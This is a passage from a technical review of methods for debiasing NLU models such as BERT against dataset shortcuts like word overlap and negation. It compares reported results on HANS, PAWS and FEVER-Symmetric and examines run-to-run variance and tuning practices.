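F1 scores, which also count false alarms, support the same conclusion. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports F1 scores on PAWS duplicates between 48.7 and 50.3 for ordinary training, product of experts and confidence regularisation. Product of experts missed more duplicates but also labelled fewer non-duplicates as duplicates. On non-duplicates, F1 was 17.6 with ordinary training, 30.9 with confidence regularisation and 61.2 with product of experts. Confidence regularisation preserved more accuracy on QQP than product of experts did, but it also left the model more reliant on the shortcut.

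*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports PAWS accuracies, averaged over five runs, of 52.7% for confidence regularisation, 51.3% for product of experts and 33.8% for ordinary training. On QQP, the three scored 89.8%, 89.1% and 90.2%. Li and colleagues, who took their figure from earlier work, list confidence regularisation at only 43.0% on PAWS. A different bias-only model might explain the gap, because $\beta$ directly controls the targets. Most PAWS pairs are non-duplicates, so these overall scores don't show how many duplicates each method misses.

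### Adding counterexamples to QQP

If QQP has too few pairs that contradict the shortcut, adding some should help. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data in stages and used the remaining 10,000 or so for testing. All 2,500 pairs together make up less than 1% of the training data.

As the number of PAWS pairs grew, ordinary BERT improved on non-duplicates and slowly got worse on duplicates. Both trends were stronger with product of experts, which reached 93% on non-duplicates but got much worse on duplicates. Confidence regularisation worked best with all 2,500 pairs, reaching 77.05% overall accuracy, compared with 71.63% for ordinary BERT. The new non-duplicates have high overlap, so the bias-only model should mostly get them wrong. Their targets then stay sharp while most others are flat, so even a small number of them are influential.

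Ordinary training may need little additional debiasing if the training data contains enough counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues report that strong models scored below 40% on PAWS without its training data and 85% with it, and still did as well as before on existing tasks.

### Soft targets without a bias-only model

Researchers now also use soft targets to limit what large language models lose during fine-tuning. *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on worked solutions written by stronger models. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of each word or word fragment in the solution towards 1. SoFT instead sets a minimum, such as 0.7. If the original model gave the word less than that, say 0.1, the word's target is 0.7, and the alternatives share the remaining 0.3 in the same proportions as in the original model. If the original model gave the word more than the minimum,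 the original model's probabilities are the target.

Jing and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, on 36,000 solutions in mathematics, coding, science and general reasoning. They tested it on four benchmarks from outside the training sources. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score on two of them, including a coding test where it fell from 68.8% to 59.3%. SoFT raised the score on all four, reaching 75.7% on the coding test.

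SoFT has no bias-only model to identify shortcuts, so it protects whatever the original model predicts well, whether that model uses sound reasoning or a shortcut.

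## How much is gained on challenge sets, and what does it cost on ordinary test data?

Four of the early papers report results for BERT trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, the challenge set where words shared by the premise and hypothesis do not guarantee entailment. Every bias-only model in the table uses overlap features, and MNLI accuracy is measured on the matched development set. An asterisk marks a setting that the team chose based on its HANS score.

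| Paper | Training | MNLI | HANS | Gain on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 8 runs | Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 | |
| | Reweighting (DFL with $\gamma = 1$) | 83.5 | 69.2 | 6.8 |
| | Product of experts (PoE) | 83.0 | 67.9 | 5.5 |
| | Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 1.6 |
| | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty* | 84.0 | 66.2 | 3.8 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 4 runs | Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.9 | |
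| | PoE | 84.2 | 66.3 | 4.4 |
| | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | 84.0 | 69.3 | 7.4 |
| | DFL, $\gamma = 3$* | 82.8 | 72.0 | 10.1 |
| Utama and colleagues, 5 runs | Ordinary | 84.3 | 61.1 | |
| | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.0 | 64.9 | 3.8 |
| | PoE | 82.8 | 69.2 | 8.1 |
| | Confidence regularisation | 84.3 | 69.1 | 8.0 |
| He and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 51.6 | |
| | PoE | 81.7 | 68.7 | 17.1 |

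He and colleagues published F1 scores for each label. HANS has equal numbers of both labels, so those scores determine the accuracies shown here.

Ordinary BERT scored between 51.6% and 62.4%, while most of the debiased models scored between 64% and 70%. The size of a gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The largest gain, 17 points in the last row, still leaves BERT slightly below DFL with $\gamma = 2$, which started from a much higher baseline. Utama and colleagues describe a 7-point gain for confidence regularisation, but their table shows 8 points.

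Whether a loss on MNLI is worth accepting depends on the data the model will be used on. If a method loses $L$ points on ordinary pairs and gains $G$ on pairs like those in HANS, it breaks even when the HANS-like pairs are a share $L/(L+G)$ of the data. In the results from Utama and colleagues, that share is about 7% for DFL with $\gamma = 2$ and 16% for PoE, while confidence regularisation lost no points on MNLI.

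For the other challenge sets, the bias-only model took only the hypothesis or the claim as input. The MNLI columns below use the mismatched data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues built their hard set from the development data, and Utama and colleagues used the hard part of the official test set.

| Paper | Training | SNLI | SNLI hard | MNLI | MNLI hard | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
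| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 90.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 77.6 | 86.0 | 56.5 |
| | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | 89.6 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 64.0 |
| | PoE | 90.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 79.2 | 86.5 | 66.3 |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | – | – | 84.7 | 75.9 | 85.8 | 57.9 |
| | Phrase-based reweighting | – | – | – | – | 85.5 | 61.7 |
| | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | – | – | 81.2 | 78.2 | 83.1 | 60.4 |
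| | PoE | – | – | 83.8 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| | Confidence regularisation | – | – | 85.0 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 60.5 |

Phrase-based reweighting is an earlier method by Schuster and colleagues. It calculates weights from the phrases in each claim that correlate with a label, without training a bias-only model.

The gains on the hard subsets are only one to three points. These subsets are part of the ordinary test data, so the trade-off also appears within a single test set. PoE gained 1.6 points on the hard third of SNLI but lost 0.4 overall, so it must have lost about 1.4 points on the remaining examples.

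The two teams got quite different results for PoE on fact verification. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained 9.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric and half a point on ordinary data, while Utama and colleagues gained 3.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric and lost 2.5 on ordinary data. They used different claim-only classifiers, and only the first team trained both models together. On a second version of FEVER-Symmetric, where ordinary BERT scored 64.4%, none of the methods Utama and colleagues tested gained more than 2.1 points.

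### Are the HANS gains better inference?

The shortcut is right on half of HANS and wrong on the other half. A model that relies on it can raise its average score by answering "not entailed" more often, without getting better at inference. Utama and colleagues raise this concern about the earlier methods, which they say might be "simply biasing models to other directions".

A rough calculation can help to separate the two effects. Suppose a model gives each pair a score for entailment and answers "entailed" whenever the score is above a cutoff. If the scores of entailed and non-entailed pairs form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

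$$d = \Phi^{-1}(a_E) + \Phi^{-1}(a_N),$$

where $a_E$ and $a_N$ are the accuracies on entailment and non-entailment cases, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the cutoff changes both accuracies but leaves $d$ the same. Better inference increases $d$.

| Paper | Training | Entailment cases | Non-entailment cases | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.4 | 26.4 | 1.5 |
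| | Reweighting | 77.7 | 60.6 | 1.0 |
| | PoE | 64.7 | 71.2 | 0.9 |
| | Learned-mixin | 98.1 | 29.9 | 1.5 |
| | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 96.1 | 36.2 | 1.4 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.4 | 25.4 | 1.5 |
| | PoE | 96.0 | 36.6 | 1.4 |
| | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | 90.0 | 48.5 | 1.2 |
| He and colleagues | Ordinary | 99.7 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| | PoE | 92.1 | 45.3 | 1.3 |
| | Deleting the examples that the bias-only model solves | 4.3 | 97.6 | 0.3 |

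The change in the last row is almost entirely a shift toward predicting "not entailed". After He and colleagues deleted every example that the hand-crafted bias-only model classified correctly, BERT predicted that label for nearly everything.

No method clearly increased $d$ in the results from Clark and colleagues or Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, so the debiased models' higher averages there could come entirely from a better-placed cutoff. With $d = 1.5$, a cutoff halfway between the two curves would give ordinary BERT about 77% on both labels, better than any debiased model in the table. Only the results from He and colleagues suggest that PoE also made BERT better at telling the labels apart. However, the bell curves are a crude assumption because HANS mixes 30 templates of very different difficulty. Comparing the models' accuracies across all possible cutoffs would be a better test.

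Removing this shortcut should nevertheless shift predictions away from "entailed". In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, so removing the evidence from word overlap lowers all the entailment scores by a similar amount. To tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones, the model also needs syntax, which debiasing can only encourage it to learn. The small losses on MNLI suggest that the shift mostly affects pairs with high overlap.

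Clark and colleagues also tested PoE on a recurrent model without BERT's pretraining. Its accuracy rose from 2.9% to 32.2% on non-entailment cases and fell from 98.3% to 75.2% on entailment cases. The value of $d$ stayed at 0.2, so the model seems to have learned no more syntax.

The gains also vary between the three types of HANS examples. With PoE, Clark and colleagues' BERT improved from 53.7% to 66.2% on subsequence cases and from 60.8% to 70.1% on constituent cases, but fell from 72.7% to 67.5% on lexical overlap. Confidence regularisation also gained most on subsequence and constituent cases (13.8 and 9.3 points), and only 0.9 points on lexical overlap. The gains from DFL with $\gamma = 2$ were more even, at between 5 and 11 points on each type.

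### Why accuracy falls on ordinary data

Clark et al. and He et al. give the same two reasons why debiasing lowers performance on ordinary test data. The first is that shortcuts are useful evidence on that data. The second is that debiasing in effect shrinks the training set, because the main model learns less from the examples that the bias-only model solves.

Utama and colleagues found that most of the accuracy lost by a PoE model trained on MNLI was on these examples. When they multiplied the bias-only model's predictions back in at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but HANS performance became as poor as before debiasing. The bias-only model can therefore supply what the main model lacks on ordinary data. This doesn't show which of the two reasons matters more, because the bias-only model would also give the right answer where the main model had failed to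 learn a sound inference.

In the deletion experiment, the models probably also lost accuracy because they learned a reversed shortcut. The bag-of-words model solves about 81% of SNLI, so deleting those examples should leave roughly 100,000 for training. BERT trained on the remainder scored 35.8%, barely better than guessing, and the Decomposable Attention model and ESIM scored 27.1% and 22.2%, worse than guessing. He and colleagues attribute such losses to the smaller training set, but too little data would not push a model below chance. The bag-of-words model is wrong about every remaining example, so words that normally indicate a label are now evidence against it. A model that learns this pattern fails on ordinary test data, where the words indicate their usual labels.

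The loss was again larger for weaker main models. With a hypothesis-only model and PoE, BERT lost 0.2 points on MNLI, ESIM lost 3.1 and the Decomposable Attention model lost 3.6.

### Variation between training runs

Two training runs of the same model can differ in HANS accuracy by more than debiasing typically gains. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

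| HANS, non-entailment cases | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many possible end points that fit MNLI about equally well, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the models that did well on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate low-loss regions of the parameter space. The first group used syntax, while the second behaved much like bag-of-words models.

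Results also depend on the training setup. Clark and colleagues' ordinary BERT averaged 49% accuracy on the non-entailment lexical overlap cases in HANS, near the top of the range that McCoy and colleagues found. In *UNMASK* (2026), the baseline scored only 9.5% on the same cases, and PoE raised overall HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%.

The instability comes largely from the way HANS was built. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of a model's accuracy into two parts. If $c_i$ is 1 when the model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ examples

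$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i \neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j)\Big).$$

The second sum is large when predictions tend to change together, as they do for HANS sentences from the same template. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 examples right. If the outcomes are independent, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the model always gets either all 1,000 right or all 1,000 wrong, the standard deviation is 50 points. Zhou and colleagues found that the second sum contributed far more to the variance than the first.

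Several models were trained ten times each, and the variation in their scores was adjusted for the size of each test set. BERT-base's scores varied 11 times as much on HANS as on MNLI, but about equally on SNLI's hard subset and MNLI. A two-point gain on SNLI's hard subset can therefore be better evidence of improvement than a four-point gain on HANS.

On HANS as a whole, the standard deviation between runs is often two to three points. With a standard deviation of 2.5 and five runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a gap of less than about three points could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gains of seven or eight points over ordinary training. The best untuned results for reweighting, DFL, PoE and confidence regularisation lie within a point of one another, so their ranking is not reliable.

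### Tuning without a development set

Developers normally choose settings on a development set and use the test set only once. HANS has no development set, and MNLI is a poor substitute. Zhou and colleagues recorded accuracy on many datasets throughout training. Scores on SNLI and MNLI had correlations above 0.95 with each other but much lower correlations with scores on the challenge sets. The version of a model with the best MNLI score may therefore be far from the best on HANS.

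Clark and colleagues considered tuning on data with a related but different shift, but had no such data for any of their tasks. They call their use of the test sets an important caveat. Utama and colleagues did not tune learned-mixin, but they used the default penalty of 0.03, which Clark and colleagues had selected on HANS.

Noise inflates the score of a setting selected this way. Suppose five settings are equally good and a team averages four runs of each, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. The highest of the five averages can be expected to exceed the true value by about 1.5 points. DFL with $\gamma = 3$, the best of five settings on HANS, beat the default by 2.7 points, so selection may explain a good part of its advantage.

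### Switching between losses by comparing attributions

Later researchers tried to keep the gains on challenge sets without losing accuracy on ordinary data. *Guide the Learner* (Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2023) builds on Amirkhani and Pilehvar's finding that the main model often reaches an answer differently from the bias-only model, so its method checks whether both models rely on the same words.

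For each model, they compute how strongly each input token (a word or part of a word) influences the predicted label, using the gradient of its score multiplied by the token's embedding. The cosine similarity $\rho$ between the two lists of influences is 1 if the models rely on the tokens in the same proportions and 0 if they rely on entirely different ones. The loss mixes PoE with ordinary cross-entropy:

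$$L = \rho^* L_{\mathrm{PoE}} + \alpha(1-\rho^*)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}, \qquad \rho^* = \rho^{\,q(y)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $q(y)$ is the probability that the product of the two models assigns to the correct label, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive settings. Suppose $\rho = 0.3$ and both settings are 1. If the product assigns the correct label a probability of 96%, $\rho^*$ is about 0.31, so cross-entropy has most of the weight and the main model still learns from the example. If the probability is only 10%, $\rho^*$ is 0.89 and the loss is mostly PoE.

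Modarressi and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones by rerunning the published code with six seeds. The table gives means, with standard deviations for the challenge sets.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 85.2 | 56.5 ± 1.4 |
| DFL, end to end | 83.9 | 66.1 ± 2.8 | 80.5 | 65.1 ± 1.5 |
| PoE, end to end | 84.1 | 63.6 ± 1.9 | 84.4 | 64.3 ± 1.5 |
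| PoE, small BERT as bias-only model | 81.1 | 68.0 ± 1.5 | 80.1 | 62.7 ± 3.0 |
| The same, plus cross-entropy | 83.3 | 66.6 ± 0.7 | 85.3 | 62.6 ± 2.5 |
| PoE with attribution similarity | 82.8 | 68.1 ± 0.7 | 85.5 | 67.0 ± 2.0 |

The new method matched the best HANS score and lost 1.9 points on MNLI, less than the other PoE model with that HANS score. On FEVER, it had the best challenge score and no loss on ordinary data. However, most of that benefit doesn't come from comparing attributions. With the same claim-only model and a fixed mixture of the two losses, accuracy was 86.1% on FEVER and 65.2% on the FEVER-Symmetric challenge set, where the new method scored 1.8 points higher. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either method. Modarressi and colleagues also tried 24 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and needed many seeds because the scores varied so much. They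 probably used the challenge sets to choose a combination, since MNLI scores barely vary.

In the reruns, DFL gained 3.3 points on HANS instead of the published 7.4, and end-to-end PoE gained 0.8 instead of 4.4, which is indistinguishable from no gain. The improvements on FEVER-Symmetric replicated much better. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported a standard deviation of only 0.2 points for DFL on HANS over four runs, compared with 2.8 in the reruns, so their four runs were probably unusually similar.

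### Masking the influential words

Li and colleagues proposed divergence-based regularisation in 2025. An ordinarily trained BERT first identifies the three tokens in each example that contribute most to its prediction. The main model then makes one prediction from the full example and another from the example without those tokens. Its loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is zero when they are identical. The method does not down-weight any examples.

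The weakness of this idea is that the correct answer often depends on the influential words. If the method hides "not" and trains the model to make the same prediction, it discourages a legitimate inference along with the shortcut. Li and colleagues therefore make masking more likely when their three-word bias-only model is more confident. They call this soft masking, as opposed to hard masking, which always hides the tokens.

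| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 |
| PoE | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 83.3 | 64.9 |
| DCT (a method that debiases features) | 84.2 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard masking | 83.9 | 67.4 | 85.4 | 64.9 |
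| Soft masking | 84.5 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 66.4 |

Soft masking gained 6.2 points on HANS with no loss on MNLI, much like confidence regularisation in its original paper. It also raised accuracy on MNLI's hard subset from 77.0% to 78.8%. In Li and colleagues' table, reweighting has the same HANS score as soft masking and Debias Mask has 68.7%, although they write that soft masking outperforms all the other debiasing methods on HANS. DCT did better than soft masking on FEVER-Symmetric.

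The table also exaggerates soft masking's advantage over older methods on ordinary data. Li and colleagues copied the rows for reweighting, PoE and confidence regularisation from a paper on unknown biases by Utama and colleagues. PoE scores 80.7% on MNLI in that paper, but 83.0%, 84.2% and 82.8% in three of the early papers, which used overlap features. Compared with those scores, soft masking's lead over PoE falls from 3.8 points to between 0.3 and 1.7. The table gives no standard deviations, so differences of a point or less on HANS can't be used to rank the methods.

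## What if there are several shortcuts, or nobody knows them?

MNLI contains at least two well-known artefacts: telltale words in the hypothesis, such as negations, and word overlap between the two sentences. Debiasing against one does little about the other. For example, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did not improve BERT's accuracy on HANS when they used just a hypothesis-only model, so they extended both of their losses to several bias-only models.

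Joint product of experts (PoE) multiplies all the predictions. With two bias-only models $b_1$ and $b_2$ and a main model $p$, the combined prediction is

$$q(k) \propto p(k)\,b_1(k)\,b_2(k).$$

Joint debiased focal loss (DFL) averages the bias-only models' scores for each label, applies the softmax and computes the weight from the result. Suppose $b_1$ gives the correct label 90% and the other two labels 5% each, while $b_2$ gives all three labels the same probability. In PoE, adding $b_2$ changes nothing. In DFL with $\gamma = 2$, it lowers the 90% to 68% and raises the example's weight from 0.01 to 0.10. If both models give the correct label 90%, DFL treats them like a single model, whereas PoE combines them into 99%, which is too high if both rely on the same evidence.

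The team trained separate models because a single classifier trained on all the features might have learned relations between the features. The table shows their results. Both MNLI columns use the mismatched development data.

| Bias-only models | Loss | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | 84.5 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis-only | PoE | 84.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| | DFL | 84.9 | 78.9 | 60.6 |
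| Overlap features | PoE | 84.6 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| | DFL | 84.3 | 77.7 | 69.3 |
| Both | PoE | 84.4 | 78.6 | 68.0 |
| | DFL | 84.5 | 78.4 | 69.1 |

Joint debiasing improved results on both challenge sets and kept most of the gain from each separate model, with almost no loss on MNLI. But it works only for shortcuts that someone has already found.

### Limiting the data or the capacity

If nobody has identified the shortcuts, the bias-only model has to learn them from the data. It receives both complete sentences, and designers restrict it in some other way so that it learns only the easiest patterns.

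In their work on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues began by testing whether BERT learns shortcuts before anything else. They added a code indicating a label to 30% of MNLI's training examples, and made it match the true label in 60–90% of those examples. Early in training, BERT scored close to 100% on test examples with the correct code and close to 0% on those with a wrong one.

A copy of the main model from this early stage gave its preferred label a probability of only about 40%, so debiasing losses based on its predictions would treat most examples alike. Utama and colleagues instead trained a separate BERT as the bias-only model, using 2,000 examples for three epochs, which made it very confident. They chose these numbers without any challenge data, by looking for 60–70% accuracy on the remaining training examples and a confidence above 0.9 in more than 90% of predictions. For the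 paraphrase dataset QQP, 500 examples and four epochs were enough.

According to Xiong and colleagues' calibration theory, an overconfident bias-only model will remove too much from the main model. To limit the damage, Utama and colleagues weaken the bias-only model's predictions as the main model trains, which they call annealing. They raise its probabilities to a power $\alpha$ and rescale them to add up to one. The power falls steadily from 1 to a minimum, usually 0.8. At 0.8, a prediction of 90% for one of three labels becomes about 83%. With a minimum of 0, the bias-only model would end up giving every label the same probability, and the main model would finish with ordinary training. In an experiment on QQP and PAWS, this setting made the main model rely on the shortcut as much as it originally had, so it can still learn a shortcut late in training.

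The table gives accuracy on MNLI and then on HANS. Ordinary BERT scored 84.5 and 61.5. The results for a known shortcut come from earlier papers.

| Loss | Known shortcut | Briefly trained BERT | With annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (DFL with $\gamma = 1$) | 83.5 / 69.2 | 81.4 / 68.6 | 82.3 / 69.7 |
| PoE | 83.0 / 67.9 | 80.7 / 68.5 | 81.9 / 66.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 / 69.1 | 83.9 / 67.7 | 84.3 / 67.1 |

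Debiasing with the briefly trained model worked about as well on HANS as debiasing with models built for the overlap shortcut, but it lowered MNLI accuracy by about two points more with reweighting and PoE, and by 0.4 points more with confidence regularisation. The drop was larger still on QQP. Reweighting raised F1 on PAWS non-duplicates from 17.6 to 69.9, compared with 51.2 when the bias model was built for a known shortcut, but it lowered F1 on QQP's own duplicates from 87.9 to 75.7.

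Debiasing without targeting a particular shortcut may help on other datasets. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested them on four other NLI datasets. Debiasing against overlap improved results on two and worsened them on two, for an average gain of 0.4 points. Using a briefly trained model as the bias-only model improved results on all four, by an average of 1.1 points.

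Sanh and colleagues limited the bias-only model's capacity instead of its data. They used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the BERT main model. It trains on all of MNLI and reaches 67% accuracy. They read 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. In 43%, it had predicted "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted "entailment" and the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. These patterns match the two well-known shortcuts, which TinyBERT had learned although nobody had specified them.

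PoE training with TinyBERT raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.8% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 81.4%. Accuracy on MNLI's hard subset barely changed (77.0% to 76.5%), although TinyBERT had learned the negation shortcut.

### Keeping the bias-only model from learning too much

A small model that sees both sentences can also learn some real inference, which PoE with a frozen bias-only model then takes away from the main model. The mixed-capacity ensembles of Clark and colleagues instead train the small and the large model together, using

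$$L = L_{\text{product}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{small}}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of the two models' product (with label frequencies as an extra factor). The second is the small model's own cross-entropy, which encourages it to learn any pattern it can represent. The large model has no such term of its own, so it tends to specialise in patterns too complex for the small one.

Both models could still learn the same shortcut. To discourage this, the method refits each model's final layer on every batch so that each model predicts the labels as well as it can on its own. Multiplying the two models' predictions then counts any shared evidence twice, which raises the loss, so training tends to remove that evidence from one of the models.

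With a small model similar to a bag of words, accuracy over ten runs rose from 75.6% to 77.6% on MNLI's hard subset and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS, but fell from 84.3% to 83.3% on MNLI. Refitting contributed only 0.3 and 0.2 points to the two gains, so most of the improvement came from joint training. Clark and colleagues chose the factor of 0.2 using development data from the same distributions as some of their challenge sets, though not HANS. When they used two models of the same size, the method often did worse than ordinary training.

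*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the problem to the softmax. Because the probabilities add up to one, evidence against two labels counts as evidence for the third. If a neutral pair has no negation and little word overlap, a weak model may rule out contradiction and entailment and become confident in "neutral", even though the pair contains no shortcut for that label. Debiasing then down-weights a useful example.

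They address this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier, called a bias expert, for each label. An ordinary TinyBERT first assigns a probability $q$ to each example's correct label. The entailment expert then gives entailed pairs a weight of $q^{\alpha}$ and all other pairs a weight of $(1-q)^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, an entailed pair has a weight of 0.98 if $q$ is 0.9 and 0.63 if $q$ is 0.1. The expert therefore learns mainly what makes entailment easy to spot, and less about the shortcuts for other labels. A softmax over the three experts' outputs gives the bias-only prediction for PoE. The main model's loss also includes some ordinary cross-entropy.

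| Bias-only model, PoE plus cross-entropy | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| One TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 83.3 | 67.9 |
| Bias experts without the weights | 82.8 | 70.0 |
| Bias experts | 82.7 | 72.6 |
| Bias experts, trained for 10,000 steps | 83.3 | 71.0 |

At the same MNLI accuracy, bias experts scored about three points higher on HANS than a single TinyBERT. However, this gain may mostly come from answering "entailment" less often. Accuracy was 93.5% on entailment cases and 51.8% on non-entailment cases. This puts $d$, which measures how well a model separates the two labels, at about 1.6, compared with about 1.5 for ordinary BERT. Jeon and colleagues used a different $\alpha$ for each task and acknowledge that they don't yet know how to tune such settings without information about the bias.

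### Shortcuts, or simply easy examples?

These methods assume that a model learns shortcuts first, or that shortcuts need little capacity. Clark and colleagues concede that this may not always be true, but they expect complex shortcuts to do less harm because models are less likely to learn them. The methods also assume that whatever a weak model learns is a shortcut, but a weak model can also learn easy inferences that are valid, such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

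The briefly trained models of Utama and colleagues learned more than the two known shortcuts. Across ten random samples, they scored 79–85% on MNLI examples that a simple overlap model gets right and 56–59% on those it gets wrong. A model that used only overlap would score close to zero on the second group. For the hypothesis-only shortcut, the ranges were 72–77% and 48–50%. The additional accuracy may come from other shortcuts or from sound inference, and we cannot distinguish the two from the bias-only model's probabilities.

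Sanh and colleagues tracked TinyBERT's predictions over training and found that the examples it confidently got right were mostly those it had learned easily from the start. The examples it confidently got wrong were in a region that earlier research had called hard to learn, which contains many labelling errors. PoE emphasises all the examples in this second group, including the mislabelled ones.

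Results on other data also suggest that a weak model can remove something useful. When Sanh and colleagues trained on SNLI, PoE with TinyBERT lowered accuracy on SNLI's hard subset from 81.2% to 78.1%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had gained 1.6 points on that subset with a hypothesis-only model. PoE with TinyBERT also lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set from the GLUE benchmark, but raised it from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail, a dataset built from science questions.

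A larger bias-only model makes the problem much worse. When the bias-only model had 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on non-entailment cases in HANS, but only 3% on entailment cases and 28% on MNLI, which is below random guessing. The two HANS scores average 50%, no better than giving the same answer every time. Sanh and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as better out-of-distribution generalisation at the expense of in-distribution accuracy.

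Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, use a different signal of easiness. Their auxiliary classifier reads the main model's internal representation of an example and predicts whether the main model will get it right. This success detector does not know the correct label. If it can nevertheless predict the outcome, they infer that the main model is probably relying on a simple feature. With $s$ as the detector's probability for the actual outcome, the example's weight is

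$$(1-s)^{\gamma}.$$

This is the DFL weight with a different probability. When $\gamma$ is 2 and the detector is 95% sure that the main model will succeed, the weight is 0.0025 if the main model does succeed. The weight is equally low if the detector is 95% sure of failure and the main model fails, so the method also down-weights predictable mistakes. Both classifiers train at the same time, but the detector's loss does not update the main model.

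Orgad and Belinkov tested BLIND on social biases, not on NLI. In one task, BERT predicted the sentiment of tweets written in African American English or mainstream US English. BLIND reduced the gap in true positive rates between the two groups from 0.267 to 0.240, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.1%. A version that used labels for the two groups reduced the gap to 0.124 at about the same accuracy. In the other task, BERT predicted people's occupations from their biographies. The gap between men and women did not shrink (0.136 before and 0.137 after), and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.6%. Some other fairness measures improved. Orgad and Belinkov attribute BLIND's effect mainly to down-weighting easy examples.

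### Proposing shortcuts as rules and testing them

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, avoids equating easy examples with shortcuts. It has a language model propose shortcuts as readable rules and then tests whether the classifier really uses them. For MNLI, the method has four steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 sentence pairs without their labels, in batches of 40. For each batch, it proposes up to five surface patterns and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false. One rule, for example, checks whether the two sentences share more than half the words of the shorter one. This produced 625 candidates.
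2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o repairs faulty rules. After the removal of duplicates, 172 rules remained.
3. A statistical test looks for rules associated with a label in 70% of the pairs and repeats the test on the other 30%. The method keeps the ten rules with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.
4. The remaining tests involve the trained classifier. It must predict the associated label unusually often on pairs where the rule applies but that label is wrong. GPT-4o then edits pairs so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. The rule passes if these edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

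Three of the ten rules linked word overlap to entailment, six linked negations and words such as "always" to contradiction, and one linked a long hypothesis to neutral. Nine of the rules passed the last step for BERT, and six passed it for RoBERTa. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered BERT's probability for entailment by 15.0 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered its probability for contradiction by 7.9 points.

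The rule that failed for both models had the strongest statistical link to its label. It applies when the premise contains a word such as "always" and the hypothesis contains a word such as "never". *UNMASK* takes the failure as evidence that models don't necessarily exploit a strong artefact. But the test had only 27 pairs, which was probably too few to tell, and the edits still lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation.

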